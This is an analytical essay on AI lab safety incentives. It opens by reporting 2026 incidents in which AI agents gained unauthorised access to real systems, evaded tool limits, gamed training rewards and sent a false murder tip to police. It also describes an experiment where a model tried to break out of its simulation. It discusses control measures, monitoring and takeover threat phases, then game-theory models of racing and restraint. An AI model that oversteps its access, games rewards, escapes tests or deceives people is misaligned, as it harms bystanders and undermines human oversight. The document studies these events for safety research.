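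OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests and left the internet connected by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

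Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to check beforehand that each environment is sealed and each task can be solved.

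If OpenAI's monitors had stopped the agents in time, Hugging Face would not have been breached, but Anthropic might not have discovered its own incidents. This case is the best evidence for the awareness argument, although a public report of a near miss might have had the same effect.

Anthropic had also increased its safety effort before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, partly because Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Internal warnings and commercial interest can therefore raise safety effort without a public failure. But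 this work did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed some releases or paused some training, but neither was stopping. The summer's events support only the claim that visible failures increase pressure for safety. Both labs restarted work after adding controls, which is not a sign of complacency. If they monitored fewer tests or moved staff off safety after a quiet year, that would be evidence that the pressure falls when there are fewer visible failures.

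### Smaller failures in October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing restrictions on data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic judged that they did minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

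On 18 July, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

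Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That is a large response to failures with so little effect, and it may reflect the heightened awareness after July. The suspension also makes it harder to judge safety by incidents, because tests without live internet can't cause this kind of failure, whatever the models would do if connected. Fewer incidents would then show that the containment worked, but not that the models had improved. Anthropic is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, and testers would need realistic simulations to see whether that succeeds.

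The number of known failures also depends on how hard companies look for them and what they publish. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the White House has required AI companies to report security incidents. Such a rule could make more failures visible even if the danger has not increased, and it could keep awareness high while labs reduce the harm.

### The cost of waiting for warnings

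The author of the Forum post would welcome more warnings, including a somewhat worse version of the Hugging Face incident in which AI systems copy themselves out and attack more data centres before people contain them. The hope is that such an event would lead governments to agree on a treaty before AI becomes able to take over. The author divides the future into three phases:

| Phase | What AI could do | What the author recommends |
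|---|---|---|
| 1 | It could not take over even without control measures, such as monitoring and restricted access | Prepare control measures but do not use them yet |
| 2 | It could take over without control measures, but not with them | Use control measures fully |
| 3 | It could take over despite control measures | AI must by then share human goals or accept correction |

The feedback is weaker in the second phase, when good controls would probably confine failures to the company. It stops working in the third phase because a serious failure would be a takeover, leaving nobody to respond to the warning.

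The plan for the first phase depends on knowing when it ends, but the author admits to not knowing and says it could be soon. A lab that held back its controls too long could face its first dangerous system with measures it had never used. OpenAI had tested its isolation before July, but the agents still found unknown flaws. A lab probably needs years of ordinary use to find such weaknesses, but that use would also prevent some of the warnings.

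The incidents that serve as warnings also harm other people. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and the Philadelphia police pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Nobody could guarantee that a larger incident would stay contained. The author calls safety work that suppresses early warnings only "a bit harmful", partly because smaller warnings might themselves lead to work that prevents larger ones. If so, leaving systems unprotected has only a small expected benefit, which has to outweigh the harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

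A warning may also lead to bad policy or none. The author accepts that governments can do too little or too much, and suspects the world would be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had lobbied for preparation before Covid-19. On this view, a disaster helps only if someone has a plan ready. The author therefore recommends funding policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties. AI companies may respond by lobbying harder, but the author expects that to cost them more than the advocacy costs the advocates.

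The case against commercially useful safety work isn't meant to apply to ambitious research on aligning future systems, which labs have less reason to fund and which prevents few failures today. Tests that expose bad behaviour are harder to classify, because they raise awareness but also help labs fix problems before the public sees them.

### Whether safety research raises overall risk

Some critics argue that technical safety research makes catastrophe more likely. Remmelt's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes this case about work at labs trying to build AGI. One version of the argument is that such research improves a lab's reputation for safety more than its actual safety, so fewer people try to restrict the lab's growth.

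The careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that a job at one of these labs, even outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. Others reply that control measures or imperfect alignment methods might work long enough for AI to do much of the remaining safety research. The 100-fold reduction OpenAI measured also suggests that ordinary safeguards can do far more than improve appearances. But OpenAI designed that test after the incident, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen.

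Another version is risk compensation. *When is AI safety research harmful* warns that safety research may reduce a system's danger to a level its developer accepts but that is still far too high for society, so the developer releases it when it would otherwise have held it back.

Critics also worry that cautious labs will adopt new safeguards and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and take the lead. This worry applies only to safeguards that slow a lab down, whereas the filters on Claude Fable 5 allowed Anthropic to sell a model it had been holding back.

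Research can also provide a warning without a real failure. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other simulated systems. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations misbehaved as badly. The company suspects that its earlier work to remove such environments prevented more severe incidents. If so, that work also deprived the public of some warnings, but the experiment showed the same danger without harming anyone.

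## When racing and restraint are both stable

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in the summer of 2026 were temporary. Keeping development at a safe pace for years would be harder, because each lab would have to keep passing up the chance to get ahead. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to do this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper from that month, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out when two labs that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

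### Two labs and a rising threshold

In the model, each lab chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1, so a racing lab outruns it. A lab that moves along the threshold at speed *g* is pacing.

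There is no hazard while both labs are at or below the threshold. Once either lab passes it, both face a hazard that depends only on the more capable lab's position, and a disaster would permanently end both labs' profits. A lab that stops above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up, because both building the system and having it are hazardous.

The model has no finish line and no single prize. Each lab earns profits continuously, at the rate

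profit = *e*^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

If α is 2 and β is 1, a lab that raises its capability by 0.01 earns about 2% more, and its rival earns about 1% less. If both advance by 0.01, each earns about 1% more. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is greater than β, so labs that advance together both gain. They also assume labs discount future profits at a rate *r* greater than α − β, since otherwise an endless race without disasters would be infinitely valuable.

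Suppose the two labs are level with each other and exactly on the threshold, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. Per unit of its current profit, each lab's expected value is

pacing forever: 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing forever: 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + hazard)

Racing makes profits grow faster, which raises the value, but the hazard lowers it in the same way as a higher discount rate.

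### Where the two boundaries come from

The main theorem divides the possibilities into three zones according to the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold | Is permanent pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | No | Yes |
| Between the two boundaries | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Yes | No |

The lower boundary comes from the case where both labs are pacing and one starts to race. The worst its rival can do in response is to race too. Profits then grow at α − β instead of *g*(α − β), a gain of (1 − *g*)(α − β), but the lab also takes on the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than that gain, the lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so permanent pacing is not stable.

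The upper boundary comes from a different situation, where one lab is ahead and on the threshold while its rival races no matter what. If the leader paces briefly, it avoids the hazard but loses some of its lead, and its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. The term β drops out because the rival moves at full speed in either case. When the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by pacing briefly, so racing in every situation is no longer a best response to a rival that does the same.

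This second result gives less protection than it may seem. If a lab is level with a rival that always races, it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's system then sets the hazard. Racing fails above the upper boundary only because the theorem requires each lab's plan to be a best response in every situation, including when one lab is ahead. The theorem also doesn't show that every equilibrium above that boundary is safe.

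The simpler game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same three zones, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the details of either model.

### A measure that ends restraint

Take α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 5. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1. Pacing forever is worth 1/4.5, or 0.222, at any hazard, while the value of racing depends on the danger:

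| Hazard | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.192 | 0.222 | Pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.222 | Pacing and racing |
| 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.222 | Racing |

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is 1.2 and the labs are pacing, so there is no risk of disaster. Someone invents a better way to contain systems that nobody fully understands, which cuts the hazard to 0.4. Racing is now worth more than pacing, so both labs race, and each lab's expected value rises by about 2%. The probability of a disaster within one unit of time rises from zero to 33%, and because the race never ends, a disaster is eventually certain.

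Fudenberg and Koh also consider plans that depend on everything the labs have done so far. They show that when the hazard is below the lower boundary and labs discount the future heavily enough, two labs that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium with credible threats. The example with a hazard of 0.4 meets both conditions, so no system of credible threats and promises would prevent the race there.

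The same invention would have helped if the labs had already been racing. Cutting the hazard rate from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers a racing industry's risk over one unit of time from 55% to 33%. The model by Stafford and colleagues showed a similar pattern in its two states.

### Safety research that makes restraint cheaper

If the hazard stays at 0.4 but safety research speeds up, so that the threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is worth 0.244 and racing is still worth 0.227, so restraint is sustainable again. Racing in every situation is not an equilibrium, because 0.4 is above the upper boundary.

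Restraint now requires less sacrifice because labs that pace can develop AI at 0.9 of their top speed, up from 0.5, without any danger. A smaller improvement would have been enough to make pacing possible. With the hazard at 0.4, pacing is just sustainable when *g* is 0.6, and racing stops being an equilibrium when *g* passes 0.8.

Lowering the danger of running ahead and raising the threshold faster therefore have opposite effects on stability, although people would call both safety work. Stability depends on the hazard divided by 1 − *g*, which compares the danger of racing with the speed that labs give up by pacing. Monitoring and restricted access mostly reduce the hazard from unaligned systems, while research that makes stronger systems dependable raises the threshold. Many projects probably do some of each, and a project that lowers the hazard could leave restraint intact if it also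 speeds up the threshold's rise enough.

Unlike a lasting increase in the speed of safety research, a single breakthrough doesn't move the boundaries. If the threshold jumps once and then continues at its old speed, the labs can race safely until they reach the new threshold, but then they face the same choice as before.

### A hazard that grows with distance

The hazard may instead rise as labs get further above the threshold. To apply the theorem in that case, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard. The effective hazard depends on how patient the labs are, because an impatient lab gives little weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race.

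One example uses a hazard of about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold, with α, β and *g* as before. At a discount rate of 3, the effective hazard is 0.90, and both racing and pacing are equilibria. At a discount rate of 5 it is 0.62, and at 7 it is 0.47, which is below the lower boundary, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The technology is equally dangerous in all three cases. A lab that needs money soon, perhaps because it has promised to buy far more computing power than it can yet afford, may therefore be unable to sustain restraint that a richer lab would accept. When the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the boundaries.

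A hazard that grows with distance also explains why very fast safety research may not end racing. When *g* is close to 1, racing labs pull away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard stays small for a long time. Pacing then avoids little danger, so labs may still race even though they would give up little by pacing.

### Why one lab cannot make the switch

Between the two boundaries, both labs would earn more if both paced, yet they may still race. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and one lab is on the threshold, 0.05 ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its expected value is 0.208. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.1 units of time. Pacing is worth 0.213 to the leader if the rival then paces too, but only 0.205 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join it.

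The leader would make the same sacrifice in both cases. It can choose its own speed but not the rival's plan, and a better plan of its own doesn't help if the rival always races. The rival has a similar problem, because if it slows down before it catches up, the leader has to wait longer for the two to become level, which makes waiting less attractive for the leader.

The size of the lead also matters. With these numbers, a lab more than about 0.098 ahead would rather race forever than let its rival catch up, even if it knew that the rival would then pace. The pacing equilibrium covers every starting point, but from some of them the labs race. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, a leader on the threshold is willing to wait no matter how far behind its rival is.

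Company leaders' public statements fit the middle zone. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence, since a leader whose company would race anyway might say the same.

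Statements can still be useful when both outcomes are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two labs could both privately prefer to pace but race anyway because neither knows that the other agrees. Below the lower boundary, common knowledge would not help, because each lab would know that the other prefers to race.

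### How the threat of racing supports restraint

Under the simplest plan that keeps both labs pacing, each lab paces until either one races, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. At a hazard of 0.8, a lab that breaks away starts a race worth 0.208 to it, which is less than the 0.222 it had while both paced. If its rival notices at once, the lab never gains a lead.

The threat is credible because, in this zone, racing is a best response to a racing rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, for any hazard that never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, permanent pacing is possible exactly when, at every point, each lab prefers it to a mutual race. The proof covers many profit formulas besides the exponential one, including some in which the two labs earn different amounts.

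An unconditional promise to pace would remove the threat. If one lab promised to stay on the threshold whatever happened, the other could race ahead and earn 0.233, more than the 0.222 it gets from mutual restraint. If the hazard were above 1, the promise would be harmless, because the danger alone would keep the other lab from racing.

The grim trigger is also harsher than necessary, because a small accidental lead does not have to end in a permanent race. In the equilibrium behind the main theorem, a lab that falls behind races only until it catches up. Both labs then pause if they are a little above the threshold, and pace once they are on it.

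But cooperation between labs can expose the public to more risk than pacing does. If labs are patient enough, they can both earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One lab pushes ahead into danger while the other waits, and then they swap. Each accepts the other's turn because its own will be so profitable. This requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to less than α, so it can't happen in the example, where *r* alone is 5 and α is 2.

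### Too far above the threshold

Labs well above the threshold have less reason to pause. They would have to wait for safety to catch up, and meanwhile their profits would not grow but the hazard would continue. With a hazard of 0.8 and *g* at 0.5, two labs that are both 0.01 above the threshold would pause. If they are more than about 0.028 above it, racing forever is worth more than waiting, and either lab can secure that value by racing on its own, so a plan to wait would fail.

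A race that starts at the threshold reaches this point after only 0.056 units of time. The middle zone is therefore like a stag hunt with a deadline. Two labs that start by racing could both gain by switching to restraint, but only if they do so soon.

Faster safety research lets labs get further above the threshold and still stop. With *g* at 0.9, they would stop even when they were up to about 0.107 above it, partly because they would have a shorter wait for each unit of distance. A single breakthrough can also help, even though it doesn't move the boundaries. If two labs are 0.05 above the threshold and the threshold unexpectedly jumps by 0.03, they are back in the range where pausing is worthwhile.

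A more dangerous technology would also raise the limit, to about 0.054 at a hazard of 1.2 with *g* back at 0.5. If the labs have paused at a distance of 0.04 and a new safeguard cuts the hazard to 0.8, they start racing again. Restraint is still an equilibrium for labs on the threshold, but these two are no longer close enough to return to it.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each lab sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, a lab may use a model internally for some time before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a deployment lag, *L*, between reaching a capability and putting it into use. During the lag, the lab earns nothing from the new capability, which creates no hazard and is invisible to the rival.

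If a lab secretly begins to race, it gains ground for *L* units of time before its rival sees the first sign. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and since neither lab can exceed full speed, the rival can't close the gap if the first lab keeps racing. Counting from when the first hidden progress comes into use, the value of cheating at a hazard of 0.8 is

value of cheating = 1/4.3 − (1/4.3 − 1/4.8) × *e*^(−4.3*L*)

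A cheating lab would get the first fraction, 0.233, if its rival never reacted, and the last, 1/4.8 or 0.208, if the rival reacted at once. The longer the rival's lag, the closer the value is to 0.233. It reaches 0.222, the value of pacing, when *L* is 0.198, so restraint is stable at shorter lags but not at longer ones. A lag of 0.198 gives the cheating lab a lead of about 0.1, which makes its profits about 10% higher than if the labs had raced level, for as long as they avoid disaster.

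The same calculation for other hazards shows how quickly the limit changes:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a lab would rather pace even if its rival never responded, so it doesn't matter when the rival finds out. Just below that level, restraint starts to depend on the lab expecting its rival to catch it racing and respond.

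Secrecy therefore makes some reductions in hazard more harmful. When a safety measure cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.8, labs that are pacing can keep pacing if there is no lag, but not if the lag is 0.3. Faster safety research again has the opposite effect. With *g* at 0.9, labs can keep pacing at any lag, even when the hazard is 0.4.

The example's unit of time is arbitrary, so the limit of 0.198 does not mean a fifth of a year. If labs discount profits at 50% a year, one unit is ten years, and the limit is about two years. The hazard is then 8% a year, and a lab that races while its rival stands still increases its profits by about 22% a year. Frontier labs' revenue has been growing much faster than that, so this conversion does not show that lags of a few months are harmless.

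Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this version of the model. A lab that slows down alone can't lower a hazard set by its racing rival. This version uses a weaker test for equilibrium, which requires only that neither lab gains by changing its plan at the start.

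### When stopping is permanent

More openness is not always better if labs can't resume after they stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops gives up development for good, perhaps because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. Unlike in the pacing model, the hazard comes only from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both labs have stopped.

If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop as long as the danger grows large enough compared with the profits from continuing. If the news is delayed, the lab that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains, so each lab prefers to stop second. Both may race until disaster if the delay is long enough. When the delay is short enough and some further conditions hold, both stop in every equilibrium, and the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the average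 delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each lab suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two labs that would be willing to stop are unlikely to race forever. The US Treasury Secretary's claim that China would never pause amounts to assuming the low-trust case.

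At moderate trust, faster detection encourages a lab to stop first, because the lab can show its rival sooner that it has stopped. But it also encourages the lab to hold out for proof that the rival has stopped, because it loses less by waiting. As detection improves, this incentive to wait can destroy the equilibrium in which both labs stop immediately, and still faster detection can then restore it.

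Which model fits better depends on the kind of restraint. A temporary slowdown, like the labs' pauses in 2026, is closer to the pacing model, where a shorter lag can only help. Cancelling data centres or dismissing research staff would be closer to the model with permanent stopping.

### Two labs, outside safety research and a known hazard

A third lab could make restraint much harder to sustain. Because the hazard depends on the most capable system, two labs that pace gain no safety if another races past them. A third lab that is far behind would not matter until it neared the threshold, but the first two would have to decide whether to wait for it. The model can't show how many labs could sustain restraint, but in the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues analyse, danger increases with the number of labs.

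In the pacing model, safety research also advances at the same speed whatever labs do, but real labs do much of this research themselves. If a pause frees staff and compute for safety work, *g* rises and restraint becomes easier to sustain. If researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause could lower *g* instead. And if outside funding displaces labs' own safety work, it will raise *g* by less than it appears to.

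*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sketches one way to include this choice. Each player decides how much to invest in safety research, which has diminishing returns. Players that invest different amounts have different chances of deploying safely, even on the same date, so they no longer have the same reason to wait. This complication doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model because its two labs share one threshold.

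Both labs also know the hazard and the threshold. If they disagree, the more optimistic lab can end restraint. In the example, a lab that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race even if its rival correctly believes it is 1.2, because it thinks racing is worth more than pacing whatever the rival does. Restraint therefore requires the labs to have similar beliefs as well as similar interests.

Research on climate agreements suggests that coordination is especially hard when the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) models countries that can avoid a catastrophe by keeping their emissions below some level. If they know the level and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this, but uncertainty about the level typically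 makes coordination collapse. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, but labs know even less about where their threshold lies, and they have no equivalent of a thermometer to measure it.

The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a disaster costs labs only their future profits. The people who run real labs presumably also care about their own lives and everyone else's. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth only about 2% more than pacing. That advantage would disappear if each lab's leaders counted a disaster as a loss about a quarter larger than the lab's entire value.

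## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

Unilateral restraint means slowing down, or spending more on safety, without assurance that rivals will do the same. In the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lab that promises unconditionally to hold back can give its rival a reason to race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, however, a lab that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed leads its competitors to slow down too, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every lab better off. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how much the commercial prize is worth and how likely each rival already is to win it.

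### Why a rival might slow down

When one lab slows down, its rival can have a reason to slow down too, because extra speed adds less to the rival's chance of being first. Suppose labs A and B both run at speed 4, and each lab's chance of being first equals its share of their combined speed. If B speeds up to 5, its chance rises from 50% to about 56%. If A has already slowed to 2, B has a 67% chance at speed 4, and speeding up to 5 raises it only to 71%. B is also more likely to be the lab that builds AGI when A slows down, so B's own safety work has more influence on whether the result is a catastrophe.

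In the pacing model, a rival's restraint doesn't make speed less rewarding for a lab, because the lab's profits grow with its capability at the same proportional rate however far behind the rival is.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a possible role for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. An ordinary new competitor makes the race they describe more dangerous, but a cautious one could encourage private labs to be more careful. They claim only that commitments and public projects of this kind help under some conditions.

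### Making the commitment believable

Suppose again that each lab's best speed is 2 plus half its rival's, so both run at 4. Lab A announces that it will run at 2. If B believes this, it slows to 3. But A's best response to 3 is 3.5, so once B has slowed down, A gains by breaking its word. B can foresee this, so if nothing holds A to its promise, B has no reason to move from 4.

A commitment to hold back therefore has to make it hard or impossible for the lab to speed up later. A published policy is weak because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Renting out much of its compute on long contracts would restrict a lab more, since it couldn't get the chips back quickly.

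Rivals also have to see that the lab is keeping its promise. A lab that holds back in secret accepts the disadvantages of restraint, but its rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about governments, which may find it harder to accept safety measures that slow development if they think other countries aren't adopting comparable ones.

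### How large the prize has to be

Even when rivals fully believe a lab's commitment to hold back, they may respond by going faster. In Gan's model, a surviving lab is worth *B* plus its expected share of the commercial prize Π. Each lab weighs the danger of going faster against the percentage by which speed raises that total. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win the prize.

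Suppose there are three equal labs, *B* is 1 and Π is 3. Each lab has a one-third chance of the prize and is worth 2 if it survives. With Gan's baseline figure for how much being early matters, a month's head start adds about 0.05 to that value, or 2.5%. If one lab drops out of contention, each of the other two has a one-half chance and is worth 2.5. A month's head start now adds 0.056, because a two-way contest depends more on speed, but that is only 2.25% of the lab's higher value. Each remaining lab has more to lose, so it accepts less danger to gain a month and slows down.

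If the prize is worth only 0.5, the result reverses, and the two remaining labs speed up. A month's head start is worth about 0.71% of a lab's value when three labs are competing and 0.75% when two are. Because the prize is a small part of a lab's value, having one fewer rival barely raises that value, and the closer contest has the larger effect.

For labs in nearly equal positions, Gan shows that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. If it is smaller, they speed up. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows:

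| Number of labs | Prize needed, as a multiple of each lab's other value | Prize needed, as a share of the industry's total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any prize | Any prize |
| 3 | More than 3 | More than 1/2 |
| 4 | More than 8 | More than 2/3 |
| 5 | More than 15 | More than 3/4 |

Restraint is most likely to spread when only two labs are racing. A large prize makes rivals more likely to follow a lab that slows down, but it also makes them race harder. If governments or the labs shrank the prize, every lab would probably go slower, but rivals might be less likely to match any further restraint by one lab.

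### When one lab in three slows down

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times each lab's other value, so rivals don't respond at all to a very small slowdown. They do respond to larger ones. The table shows what happens when one lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to capability research, starting from a race in which all three use 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%:

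| Restrained lab's capability share | Rivals' capability share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if a common rule sets the same share for all | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% (the coordinated level) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. Their response lowers it by only about 4 more percentage points, even though they cut capability research by almost a third. That cut delays them by only about two months, from 18 to 20, because their compute keeps growing.

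These figures also depend on Gan's assumption that each of the three labs contributes its own share of the industry's hazard, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost all of its share. If the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is in front, as in the pacing model, 27% is too optimistic for a lab whose rivals are level with it.

### The lead a restrained lab gives up

At the coordinated level, the restrained lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. Gan's payoff formula implies that its expected value falls by about a fifth, despite the lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because it is more likely to win the prize and to survive to collect it.

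A lab loses much less with milder restraint. If it cuts its capability share to 10%, it arrives about ten months after its rivals and still has a 19% chance of the prize. Its expected value falls by only about 2%, because better odds of survival offset most of the loss. The risk to everyone falls by 7 percentage points.

However, investors who ignored the possibility of catastrophe would see the lab's value fall by about 23%. A lab that takes that possibility into account can therefore be nearly indifferent to modest restraint and still be unable to justify it to shareholders. Doing less research would also free up compute for serving customers. This would at first bring in money that Gan's formula leaves out, but the lab's models would be weaker than those its rivals could offer.

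### Whether the leader or a laggard holds back

The restrained lab in these examples starts level with its rivals. If it starts ahead, its rivals are more likely to respond by speeding up. With Gan's baseline prize, a rival slows down when another lab holds back only if its own chance of winning is above one third. Suppose the leader has a 55% chance and the two others have 22.5% each. When the leader eases off, their chances rise toward one third and each month's head start gains them a larger percentage, so they speed up. By the same formula, they wouldn't drop below their original pace until the leader's chance had fallen to roughly 7%.

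If the lab that holds back is instead a laggard with a 10% chance of winning, its two rivals have 45% each, and both slow down as their chances rise. The effect is small because the laggard was unlikely to win anyway.

In the race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice*, a binding safety commitment by the runner-up can reduce the risk of disaster even though the runner-up's system never affects the outcome. With two labs, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the runner-up could bind itself never to let its own safety fall below 0.2, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6 and still win, which would reduce the risk to 40%. An announcement that the runner-up could reverse would not help, because the leader cuts safety in response to what the runner-up might do.

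Suppose the leader raises its safety to 0.6 without any such commitment from the runner-up. The runner-up will then set its own safety just under 0.2 and win, because it gains nothing by losing. This raises the risk of disaster to about 80%. A leader in this model can give up its advantage to be safer, but if it gives up more than that, a less careful lab wins instead.

A leader's restraint still has some advantages that these calculations leave out. A leader has more to hold back, since its most capable system may be the most dangerous in the industry. The leader may also have knowledge that its competitors would otherwise copy, so slowing down could slow them too.

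### What people did in a race

Nobody has tested these predictions on AI companies, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in a comparable position. The 338 participants played online in pairs, each taking the role of a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and always earned 1.4 points more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

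The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to how often the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

Domingos and Han found no support for either of the main predictions they had registered in advance. Play did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and they found no evidence that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, predicted how they played. After the first round, players chose unsafe about 56% of the time at both the 60% and 90% levels. At the 90% level, a winner who chose unsafe that often had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose unsafe 64% of the time.

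The clearest pattern in their exploratory analyses was the response to a rival's unsafe move. The coefficient was 0.607 in a logistic regression, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices, which means that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player who would have chosen unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. (This is the estimate for players whose own last move was safe.)

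The size of this effect is uncertain. In the regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more inclined to take risks than others, which would make the two players seem to react to each other more than they did. Domingos and Han treat the results as associations, not causal effects.

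Still, the direction supports the idea that restraint can spread. It also fits the argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing is less attractive than a table of fixed payoffs suggests. If rivals respond this way, a lab that holds back benefits partly by not provoking them to speed up.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker and gives little support to the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with less unsafe play (coefficient −0.296), but this result was barely significant. It was no longer significant when Domingos and Han left players' first choices out of the regression. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead changed direction.

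The rules gave players who were behind another reason to be unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. By contrast, an accident with a lagging AI lab's system could still harm the lab and everyone else.

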